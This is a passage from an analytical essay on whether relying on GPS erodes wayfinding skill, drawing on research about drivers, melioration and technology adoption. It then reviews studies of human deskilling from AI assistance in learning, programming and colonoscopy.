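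The most interesting comparison is with bus drivers and pilots, who also sit at the controls of a vehicle but plan routes less. The most serious problem is the difference in age at death. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study reporting lower Alzheimer's deaths in certain professions*, points out that the taxi and ambulance drivers died at around 64 to 67 on average, compared with around 74 for people in other jobs. Alzheimer's disease usually begins after 65, so many of the drivers may have died of something else before it could appear. Women also develop the disease more often than men, and only 10 to 22 per cent of the drivers were women, compared with 48 per cent of people in other jobs. Statistical adjustment reduces these problems but may not remove them.

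People may also have sorted themselves into these jobs. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that early Alzheimer's disease kept people out of driving, because symptoms normally appear after working age. That doesn't rule out another possibility, raised by Robert Howard, a professor of old age psychiatry also quoted by the Science Media Centre. People with strong spatial skills may do well in such jobs, and those skills, rather than the jobs themselves, may let their brains absorb more damage before symptoms show.

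Patel and colleagues describe their findings as "hypothesis generating", according to BMJ Group's *Alzheimer's disease deaths lowest among taxi and ambulance drivers* (2024). Death certificates don't record GPS use, so the study could not compare drivers who used it with those who didn't. Howard expects satnavs to weaken the protective effect, if there is one, but he calls it premature to tell drivers to switch them off. There is even less reason to think that GPS use leads to dementia in people who don't drive for a living.

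### Is a skill shared with a phone lost?

Counting these as losses assumes that the skill belongs to the person alone. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address there. The notebook explains why Otto walks to 53rd Street just as Inga's memory explains why she does. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was there before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

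Clark and Chalmers think that something a person can look up belongs to her mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it without question. He also wrote the address down because he had once accepted it, though they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. For many drivers, a phone meets the first three conditions but usually not the fourth, since the driver has never seen most of the routes it gives her. Someone who accepts the argument might reply that wayfinding is an ability and doesn't depend on having accepted particular facts in the past.

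On this view, the driver and her phone together find their way better than she ever did alone, and nothing has been lost. Much of the research on GPS tests people without it, which by this reasoning is like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that his memory has got worse.

The obvious reply is that phones run out of power, lose their signal and get stolen. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this, arguing that brains also fail, through sleep, drink and injury, yet nobody concludes that memory isn't part of the mind. In their view, the resource only has to be generally available when the person needs it. This is a good answer for a driver in a well-mapped city, whose phone is probably available on all but a few trips a year.

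The answer is less convincing for failures that affect many people at once. A person who forgets the way can ask someone else, but jamming cuts off the signal for everyone nearby. The answer is even weaker when the device is most likely to fail in the conditions that make the skill necessary, as when an Arctic winter freezes the screen.

A person can also use her own knowledge to notice when a working device is wrong. The receiver that led the search party towards the floe edge was working perfectly, and Alianakuluk caught the mistake because he knew something about the ice that wasn't in the receiver. Someone who leaves all the navigation to her phone loses that check, even if the phone never fails. By contrast, one hunter who had to abandon a sled on flat ground used the snowdrifts and a distant hill to get back to roughly the right place, then asked Aporta to use his GPS for the last 900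 metres. The hunter and the GPS together navigated better than either would have alone, but only because the hunter had kept his own skill.

### Does practice bring it back?

The best recent evidence that older people can improve at wayfinding comes from a conference abstract, *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency* (Marquardt, Vockert and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight healthy adults aged 62 to 84 trained for three weeks on a medical campus in Magdeburg, Germany. A phone app showed them several places on a map, which they had to find on foot while the phone recorded their movements. Another 20 people walked just as far without having to find anything.

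After training, people were better at pointing to places in a virtual copy of the campus and at drawing a map. The walkers did not improve at either, so exercise alone doesn't explain the change. The people who trained did no better on a word-learning test, which makes it less likely that they improved because they were more motivated or more used to being tested.

It is harder to decide whether the participants gained a skill or just knowledge of the campus, because they trained and took the pointing test there. Three weeks of looking for buildings would have taught them where the buildings are. To show a better general ability, the researchers would have had to test people somewhere new, as in the trial proposed in the previous section. The abstract also reports no delayed test and doesn't say whether participants were randomly assigned to train or walk. Marquardt and colleagues did not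 select people who had lost skill through GPS, either. Still, people in their seventies can evidently learn a place quickly when a task makes them look for things, and London's trainees, whose average age was about 38 to 40, show that much greater learning is possible in midlife.

The Magdeburg app tracked people by satellite but left them to find their own way. A navigation company could offer a similar setting that shows a destination and a map and helps only after a wrong turn. Other designs require less effort from the traveller. In an experiment that Morrissey and colleagues cite, Wunderlich and Gramann gave people directions that mentioned landmarks, and those people learned more about an unfamiliar environment without trying to. Displays that show more of the layout, such as those Münzer tested, also help people learn a place. Ordinary apps could adopt either change, though the second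 might lead to a few more wrong turns. No experiment has yet tested whether people who use such designs become better at finding their way without a device.

### Institutions that keep the skill on purpose

A few organisations require their members to be able to navigate unaided. London still makes taxi drivers pass the Knowledge, although a free app can now plan a route between any two of the 25,000 streets it covers. The examination works because the licence depends on it. Candidates take a series of oral tests, and those who qualified in Woollett and Maguire's study had taken about 16 on average. The process is very demanding. Only about half of the trainees in the study qualified, and those who stopped mostly blamed the time it took, money or family duties.

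The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position from the sun and stars, as GPS became standard at sea. It brought the subject back in 2015, when the Navy had grown worried about attacks on its electronic systems. The academy needs some officers to be able to use a sextant if the satellites become unavailable, even if they prefer GPS, so a basic competence is enough. This is a much less demanding aim than London's, and perhaps a more realistic model for everybody else.

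Igloolik tried a third approach, teaching the old skill through the new device. Its research centre ran GPS courses in Inuktitut, the local language, and produced a training CD-ROM. The organisers hoped that young people's fascination with the receivers would lead them to learn how to travel and survive on the land. More hunters used GPS afterwards, and interest in Inuit wayfinding also seems to have grown. But nobody formally evaluated the programme, so it is not known how many of the young hunters learned to read the snow.

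## Did anyone choose to depend on satellite navigation?

The US Naval Academy decided in 2015 to teach its students to navigate by the stars again, and London still requires its taxi drivers to learn the streets. Few private drivers have made a similar decision about whether to keep their own navigation skills. Most who depend on GPS came to do so one trip at a time, without deciding to. The claim that nobody chose this dependence can mean at least three things.

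### Undecided, unforeseen or unwelcome

A result is undecided if nobody ever settled the question as a whole, unforeseen if the people whose decisions produced it did not expect it, and unwelcome on reflection if people who understood what they had gained and lost would not endorse it. These features don't always occur together. Two friends who fall into the habit of having lunch every Friday never decided to, and may be very glad of it. Someone who moves abroad for a job makes a single decision, knowing what to expect, and may still wish five years later that she had stayed. Only an unwelcome result gives people a reason to change anything. The other two features matter because nobody has checked a result that nobody decided on or expected.

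Governments did make single, public decisions about satellite navigation. The American ones concerned the accuracy of the signal and phones that report their position. They had nothing to do with wayfinding skill, and officials would almost certainly decide the same way today. If officials are worried about anything now, it is that ships and aircraft depend on one faint signal, not whether commuters know their own town.

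Firms came closer to choosing routine use. TomTom and Google both deliberately tried to get people to use navigation every day, even on familiar routes. Nothing suggests that they wanted customers to forget how to find their way, but they had little reason to check whether this was happening. Customers got the quick arrival they wanted, and the firms didn't lose money if those customers became worse at finding their own way.

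Drivers plainly never decided to rely on satellite navigation. Some people did foresee the risk. The elders of Igloolik feared a loss of skill in 2001, and before Google made spoken guidance free, experimenters had already found that guided walkers learned less about a place. But a driver buying a device for a trip to an unfamiliar town was unlikely to hear about this. The hardest question is whether drivers would endorse the result, and the answer depends partly on how they came to rely on satellite navigation.

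### The railway that nobody voted to close

"The Tyranny of Small Decisions", a 1966 article by the American economist Alfred Kahn, is the classic account of a result that nobody decided on. His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), is the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s the railway was the only reliable way to get there in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway did not earn enough to continue the service and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who used it.

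Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip, and could reasonably assume that the train would still be running next time. The railway had to decide whether to keep the whole line, based on the total number of trips. Kahn argues that this total can be a poor measure of what travellers want. If a hundred people each choose the bus on a sunny day, the line may close, even though most of them would have voted to keep it if asked.

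Kahn also suggested a test for whether such a loss is real. Each resident should ask herself how much she would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If that is more than she spent on tickets, the market failed to reflect what she wanted. The same test works for wayfinding. A driver could ask how many extra minutes and wrong turns she would accept each year to keep the ability to find her own way, a choice that no single trip presents.

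The comparison with Ithaca fails in one important respect, because a driver can keep her own skill by switching off her phone, but a traveller could not have saved the railway line on her own by always taking the train. A popular Big Think account of Kahn's idea proposes that the line's closure might equally count as a failure of human psychology. That seems wrong about the railway, since one loyal passenger would have had a slow journey without preventing the closure. It is a better description of the driver, whose small decisions mainly affect herself.

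Kahn's argument does apply to the help with wayfinding that people provide for one another. Shops stock paper maps because enough customers buy them, and a passer-by can describe the way to the station partly because strangers used to ask. If most people stop buying maps and asking for directions, both may become hard to get, even for someone who has kept her skill. No individual could prevent this, just as no individual could prevent Ithaca from losing its passenger trains.

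### Judging one choice at a time

A person's small choices can add up to something she would not have wanted. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) study what they call distributed choices, which people make repeatedly over a long period, such as how much to save, how often to exercise or how to spend their free time. When people complain about their own choices, they usually mean these, saying that they work too hard, eat too much or waste time. Herrnstein and Prelec argue that such choices can be predictably worse by the person's own preferences, because she compares the options as they are now and ignores how choosing one affects the value of both later. Their theory implies that people will spend too little time on anything that becomes more rewarding the more they do it, and finding one's own way looks like such an activity.

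Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call the neglected effect an "internality", a cost that a person imposes on herself later and leaves out of her decision now. The term is modeled on "externality", a cost imposed on someone else, such as smoke from a factory. In their example, someone can eat as much free hamburger and caviar as she likes. Hamburger always tastes the same to her, but she enjoys caviar less the more of it she has eaten lately. If she always picks what she would enjoy more at that moment, she will eat caviar until it is no better than hamburger. Rationing the caviar would have kept it special.

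They also describe a workaholic caught in a vicious circle. His long hours spoil his time with family and friends, which makes work more attractive by comparison, so he works even longer. Anxious navigators may come to depend on GPS through the same kind of loop.

The evidence that people behave like this comes from simple laboratory games. In a 1986 experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues summarise, 17 people had ten minutes to earn as much as they could by pressing either of two keys, each of which paid two cents a press. After each press they had to wait before pressing again. The wait was always two seconds shorter after one key than after the other, but the more often someone had pressed this faster key in their previous ten choices, the longer the wait after both keys. The best strategy was to press only the slower key. None of the 17 people did, and more than 40 per cent pressed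 the faster key at least nine times out of ten. Pressing only the faster key would have earned two-thirds of the maximum. Later versions of this task, known as the Harvard game, have often given similar results, according to *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*.

Herrnstein and colleagues then ran experiments to find out what makes the mistake more likely. Three of their results are relevant to navigation.

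The first concerns how long the effects of a choice last. People chose the better option about half the time when the wait depended on their last three choices, but only about 15 per cent of the time when it depended on their last ten, although ten choices took less than a minute. If a driver's skill depends on what she has done over several years, the effect of each choice should be far harder to notice.

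Seeing numbers also helped people choose better. They chose the worse option 78 per cent of the time when it gave a quicker payment, and 31 per cent of the time when it gave a larger payment and the screen showed the amount. A navigation app shows the arrival time in minutes, but it doesn't show how well the driver would manage without it.

Explanations helped less than one might expect. None of the 12 people who had no hint came close to the best strategy, and one of 12 did after a vague hint that repeated choices might change the speed of payment. Another 12 people read exactly which option speeded up both payments and which slowed them down, and only three came close. Some people who went against their hint said that they hadn't believed it, or that their own results had made them doubt it. Telling drivers that guidance weakens their skill may therefore do little to change their habits,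 because on every trip they will find that guidance works.

These experiments differ considerably from driving. The players were students and other volunteers who earned about $10 for an hour of pressing keys, and none of them was giving up an ability they already had. Herrnstein and colleagues themselves call melioration "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice. People avoid drugs for fear of addiction, go hungry before a good dinner and take boring exercise. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, treat the behaviour as rational. That view has some merit, because a player who doesn't know the rules has to learn them by experiment and can reasonably act on what she sees.

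### When does a fading skill become a trap?

Even if drivers ignore the effect on their skill, they may not end up worse off. An example with invented numbers shows what else has to be true for them to be worse off. Let x be the share of a driver's trips on which she uses GPS. A trip on which she finds her own way is worth 10 − 4x, so its value falls from 10 to 6 as she gets out of practice. A guided trip is worth 16 − 8x, which also falls as her skill fades, perhaps because she can no longer tell when the directions are wrong.

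A guided trip is worth more than a self-guided one at every value of x, by 6 − 4x. A driver who compares the two before each trip will therefore choose guidance every time and end up at x = 1, where each trip is worth 8. But her average trip is worth

x(16 − 8x) + (1 − x)(10 − 4x) = 10 + 2x − 4x²,

which is highest at x = 0.25, where it is 10.25. She would do best to use GPS for a quarter of her trips, and by using it for all of them she does worse than if she had never owned it.

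If a guided trip is instead always worth 16, however weak her skill, the average becomes 10 + 2x + 4x². This increases with x and reaches 16 at x = 1, so full reliance is her best choice.

| Share of trips with GPS (x) | Value of a self-guided trip | Value of a guided trip | Average value | Average if a guided trip is always worth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 14 | 10.25 | 10.75 |
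| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 10 | 9.25 | 13.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Her skill fades by the same amount in both versions. In the version without a trap, guidance becomes more attractive as she gets worse at managing without it, just as work does for the workaholic, but she is still right to use it. So neither a fading skill nor a growing preference for the device is enough to conclude that someone has made a mistake. Relying on the device is a mistake only if the skill matters for something other than the trips on which she would have used it.

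Wayfinding skill may matter on guided trips. Suppose the value of these trips falls from 16 to 16 − b when she relies on GPS completely. With these numbers, full reliance remains the best policy until b reaches 5, almost a third of a guided trip's value. If b is more than 6, she would have been better off without GPS. If b is more than 10, guided trips become worse than unguided ones, and even a driver who thinks only about the present trip will stop before she reaches full reliance. Such a driver therefore relies fully on GPS and ends up worse off than without it only when b is between 6 and 10.

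The other possibility is that the skill is worth something outside her trips, for example because she enjoys knowing her town or wants to be able to direct a visitor. Suppose a guided trip is still worth 16, but full reliance loses her c per trip in this way, and partial reliance loses her proportionately less. Full reliance is then worth 16 − c, compared with 10 for doing without GPS. It is a mistake only if c is greater than 6, the guided trip's original advantage.

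These thresholds depend on numbers that don't describe any real driver, but evidence can inform the comparison they call for. In a well-mapped city, a guided trip goes almost as well for someone with a poor sense of direction as for anyone else, and the measured links between GPS use and skill are small, so a trap is unlikely. On sea ice, b could be enormous. c could also be enormous if guidance led to dementia, but the evidence for that is very weak.

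### Four ways to arrive at the same habit

Drivers who use guidance equally often may do so for quite different reasons. One may know what she is giving up and think it worthwhile, which is an informed trade. Another may never have considered that today's trip affects her skill, which is melioration. A third may know and care about the loss of skill but give it too little weight whenever she is about to set off, which economists call present bias. A fourth may want to find her own way but have difficulty doing so because her employer's app gives the route or because nobody puts up signs any more.

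| Explanation | How she would react to learning that her skill has faded | What would make her use guidance less |
|---|---|---|
| Informed trade | No surprise and no regret | Travelling where the skill matters more |
| Melioration | Surprise, and regret if the skill matters to her | Seeing how her skill is changing, or a clear explanation |
| Present bias | No surprise, but regret, and plans to cut down that she doesn't keep | A commitment made in advance, such as an app that she can't switch on for the drive to work |
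| Changed surroundings | Annoyance at her circumstances more than at herself | Better signs and maps, or an employer who lets drivers choose the route |

These are hard to tell apart by counting trips. Herrnstein and colleagues use a number, μ, for the weight people give to the later effects of a choice, from 0 for someone who ignores them to 1 for someone who counts them fully. In the example, increasing x lowers the value of her guided trips at a rate of 8x and that of the others at a rate of 4(1 − x), or 4 + 4x in total. She will keep increasing her use of GPS as long as 6 − 4x, its advantage on the trip, is greater than μ(4 + 4x). If μ is 1, she stops at a quarter of her trips. If μ is a half, she stops at two-thirds, and if it is a quarter or less she never stops. A driver who uses guidance for two-thirds of her trips may therefore know the full loss and give it half its weight, or she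 may believe the loss is half what it really is. To tell which, we would have to ask her what she knows.

The best evidence that people make an informed trade is that they adjust their use of GPS to the situation. Topete and colleagues ran two preregistered studies, one online with 188 people and one in the laboratory with 61. They asked participants, mostly students of about 19 or 20, how often they used each GPS function in eight situations, from going somewhere for the first time to going somewhere they had been more than ten times. Participants used turn-by-turn directions less with each increase in familiarity. Those who thought they had a poor sense of direction used guidance more in every situation. Topete and colleagues had expected this group to cut down less as places became familiar, because such people depend on GPS more, but found no reliable difference. They conclude that people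 often use GPS to add to what they know of a place, instead of replacing it.

This is good evidence that drivers don't follow their phones everywhere. It is also evidence against the assumption in the example above that a guided trip is always better. Near home it often isn't, which naturally limits how much most people rely on guidance. YouGov's American figures show the same thing.

Topete and colleagues found that people used guidance less after a few visits than on the first, but this doesn't show that the trade is informed. On a road that a driver knows well, spoken directions are no help and may be annoying, so she would switch them off even if she thought only about the present trip. People who trade knowingly should differ most from people who meliorate, choosing whatever is best for the present trip, on trips where the driver half knows the way, such as the third visit to a friend's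 new house. Guidance would still save her a wrong turn, but she would also learn the most on that trip by doing without it. Someone who values knowing the way would switch it off then. The study did not show whether people had cut down as soon as they would have wanted to.

The answers also have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. People chose from a coarse scale of "never", "sometimes" and "often or always", and they may underestimate how much they use guidance. Topete and colleagues found no link between wanting to make a good impression and reporting less use. They suggest that future studies track what people do with their phones. The study also measured familiarity by number of visits, but someone who has followed spoken directions to the same place six times may still not know the way.

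Melioration has a different kind of support. Several findings suggest that people don't notice what they are losing, so they can hardly be making an informed trade. The walkers in Kyoto were no less confident after using the phone map, and the drivers in Montreal came to rely on GPS more without feeling more dependent on it. Earlier surveys found that people who feel dependent on GPS are somewhat less likely to believe that navigation ability can improve, and Topete and colleagues confirmed this (r = −0.29). Someone who thinks she was born with no sense of direction has no reason to value the practice she gives up. But she may hold that belief, and need GPS, because she has always got lost.

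A driver can also be right to rely on satellite navigation without knowing how it affects her wayfinding skill. Nobody investigates every small drawback before accepting it, and if the loss of skill makes little difference to her life, she would have made the same choice with full information. Her ignorance does harm only if the loss is larger than she supposes.

There is less evidence about present bias. Herrnstein and colleagues tested for impatience by running their game in two forms. In one, people earned every coin that dropped. In the other, they lost a coin each time one dropped, so an impatient person who picked the faster option would do well by accident. People did slightly better when they were losing coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the consequences in the game followed within seconds, not years. Outside the laboratory, the LAist reporter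 planned to give up GPS but never did. That fits present bias, unless she had found in the meantime that she liked knowing about the traffic.

Changed surroundings are the most likely reason that people who drive for a living depend on satellite navigation, if the company's app gives them the route along with the job. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks, more broadly, that technology limits people's freedom most pervasively by already being there. People argue about whether to accept new inventions but take cars and power plants for granted as part of the world they were born into. A driver who got her licence in 2015 never had a say in whether her friends should describe the way to their house or just send her the address.

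For private drivers, though, opting out still seems easy. Many of the Americans YouGov polled never use turn-by-turn directions near home, and a few never use them even in places they don't know. Road signs are still there, and almost anyone with a phone has a map that shows their position and lets them choose the route. If opting out became hard, we would expect people who had kept their skill to start using guidance too, and to complain about it. That pattern would distinguish this explanation from the others.

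Most ordinary drivers probably combine the first two. On a trip to a strange city, the gain is so large and obvious that it hardly matters whether they have thought about their skill. On partly familiar routes near home, the gain is only a minute or two and the lost practice is greatest, so drivers are most likely to lose more than they gain there without noticing. Herrnstein and colleagues took a similar view of their own subject, and thought it more useful to ask when people take later effects into account than whether they ever do.

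### Would drivers endorse it?

The political theorist Langdon Winner uses the term "technological somnambulism" for taking up technologies without deciding to. He writes that people "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". He attributes this partly to the beliefs that tools are neutral, so only their uses need thought, and that technology changes of its own accord, so people can only adapt. He rejects both beliefs. According to course notes on his essay, *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he objects that the second ignores the genuine choices that come up along the way. He compares taking up a technology to signing a contract and learning the terms afterwards.

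The contract metaphor describes early buyers well, since they could not have known what ten years of guided driving would do to them. Sleepwalking fits less well, because people who switch guidance off near home are paying attention to what it does for them. But they seldom examine the combined effect of all their trips, which is Kahn's complaint more than Winner's.

Some communities do consider a technology's overall effect. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, judge new technologies by whether they fit the community's values. Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism*, a glossary entry from the University of Texas, explains that they put a single telephone in the centre of the community, for emergencies. They have also been among the quickest to adopt solar power, which they think suits their way of life, so judging technologies this way doesn't always mean rejecting them.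 But a shared rule binds people who disagree with it. That is easier to justify for something that changes how neighbours treat one another, as a telephone in every house might, than for a habit that mainly harms the person who has it.

Surveys that ask drivers whether they regret relying on GPS would help, but a yes or no would be hard to interpret. People can't regret a loss they haven't noticed, and someone who learned to drive with a phone has no earlier skill to miss. GPS may also have changed what drivers want. Winner calls this "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from his book, describes as people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. A driver who once liked knowing her way around may come to think that a good trip is a fast one. She would then sincerely say that she has no regrets, though GPS helped form the standard she is judging it by.

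Kahn's test avoids some of this. Researchers could first show drivers how well they find their way in an unfamiliar place, compared with similar people who usually manage without guidance, and then ask how much time they would give up each year to do as well. It would be better still to offer them a way to improve, for instance an app that stays silent on half-known routes unless the driver goes wrong, and record who still uses it after six months. Drivers who refuse after seeing their own results would be endorsing their reliance about as clearly as anyone can. Those who accept but return to full guidance within weeks would be showing signs of present bias.

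Many city drivers would probably refuse, and sensibly, because the measured losses are small. But they need not accept or reject GPS as a whole. People in Igloolik tried to teach GPS use and wayfinding together. Herrnstein and colleagues point out that people have long used customs to manage choices that turn out badly when made one at a time, such as eating three meals a day, or having one drink before supper and no more. A driver could follow a similar rule by using guidance on the way to a new place and finding her own way back.

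## Do people who hand cognitive tasks to AI lose skill in the same way?

The Polish doctor Marcin Romańczyk compared colleagues who might do worse without AI to drivers. "We call it the Google Maps effect," he told MedPage Today (2025), explaining that people who are used to the app struggle when they have to use an ordinary map.

People may do worse without a tool because they never learned the skill, because they learned it and lost it, or because they don't try as hard. Someone who has AI write her first programs may never learn to program. A doctor with 25 years of practice who relies on AI may become worse at spotting disease. Either of them may instead be able to do the work but give up sooner because she is used to having help. Researchers and journalists often call all of this deskilling, but only the doctor who gets worse has lost a skill. Someone who has stopped trying might recover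 as soon as she has a reason to try, while someone who never learned needs teaching.

The experiments on single GPS-guided trips examined learning, while Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up of 13 drivers examined the loss of an existing skill. None of the GPS studies described earlier counted how often people gave up when they had to navigate without help, so they provide almost no evidence about effort.

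### Learning less in the first place

The best-known experiment on learning with AI is a high-school mathematics trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who practised with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Most of their conversations with the chatbot included at least one request for a solution. Like the walkers in Kyoto, these students did not realise that their performance had suffered.

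Bastani's team gave other students a chatbot that offered hints instead of answers. Maier and colleagues report that this prevented the loss, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, write that it only partly reduced the harm. Even with this chatbot, students did no better in the exam than those who practised without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, a package of reusable code, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower. That is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010), though with 52 people the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Any time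 they saved was not statistically significant. A driver who follows a satnav usually gets an easier trip in exchange for learning less, but these developers learned less and gained little time.

The lowest scores came from developers who delegated the work to the AI. This is weaker evidence than the overall difference, because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to have AI, but those people chose whether to delegate. Developers who were already struggling may have delegated more.

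Smaller programming studies give mixed results. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, describe an experiment with 15 people in which an AI assistant improved performance but not understanding of the code. Another, with 21 people, found no major difference in understanding. In their own experiment, 35 students, academics and developers solved one programming task by themselves and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors the researchers had planted in both programs. On average, people finished the search 20 per cent faster in code they had written themselves and found 11 per cent more of the errors. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

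As with the guided trips, this shows only that people knew less about one piece of code, not that they had become worse programmers.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation. Students who could use AI while studying gained roughly a quarter more, on a test that did not allow it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Cheating may explain some of the initial advantage, since students who had been given AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI later performed worse.

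*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study that varied how much it cost to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked much more often when help was cheap. Between the tests before and after, the average reward people earned without help rose by 1.95 for those who had no AI, 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. We would expect this order if people lost some practice each time they asked for help, but the difference between cheap AI and no AI could easily be chance (t = 1.30).

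### Experienced doctors without their detector

The only direct evidence that AI erodes an established clinical skill comes from colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

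Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because the software was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

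The two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload might explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the looking, and that patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

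Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software arrived. In randomised trials the software usually raises detection, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that exposure to AI had also weakened the skills of the doctors who worked unaided in earlier trials, which would have made the software look more useful than it was.

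Critics also object that other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth matches the one in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change, but they were rare in both periods.

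Even if the AI did cause the fall, doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a loss of effort or attention, which might return if the software were permanently withdrawn.

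Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI software. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

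| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not tested |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | not tested | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | not tested | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after giving up the software than before using it. Exposure to AI multiplied the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. The corresponding figure in Norway was 0.93 for experienced doctors (interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the others (0.79 to 1.34). Both intervals exclude 0.69, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in either group.

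Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their study could not confirm this because it did not test doctors unaided during the period when they were using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them performed few examinations in the last phase.

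Beginners may even benefit from training with the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors first trained with it later did better on their own than doctors trained conventionally. But the study looked back at only six doctors, and individual differences between them could easily have produced the result.

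Pilots have used automation for much longer. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots largely kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Wayfinding is more like these mental skills than like manual flying.

### Giving up sooner

The clearest evidence that AI can make people try less hard comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside each problem. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems. Participants could skip any problem,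 with no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

The second experiment repeated this with a test of basic ability at the start, and the third used reading comprehension. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. The table shows the results for the last three problems, when nobody had AI. The bottom row is approximate because it is calculated from the averages above it.

| Last three problems | Fractions, first experiment: AI earlier / no AI | Fractions, second experiment: AI earlier / no AI | Reading: AI earlier / no AI |
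|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 185 / 120 | 308 / 277 | 85 / 83 |
| Solved | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Skipped | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% | 8% / 1% |
| Solved, of those not skipped | 71% / 83% | 79% / 83% | 83% / 90% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment was not significant. Skipping explains only part of the gap, because they also did worse on the problems they attempted.

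The first experiment probably overestimated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. The rule excluded almost no one with AI but more than a quarter of the others, presumably including many of the weakest. When the researchers instead screened people with a test given before anyone had AI, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

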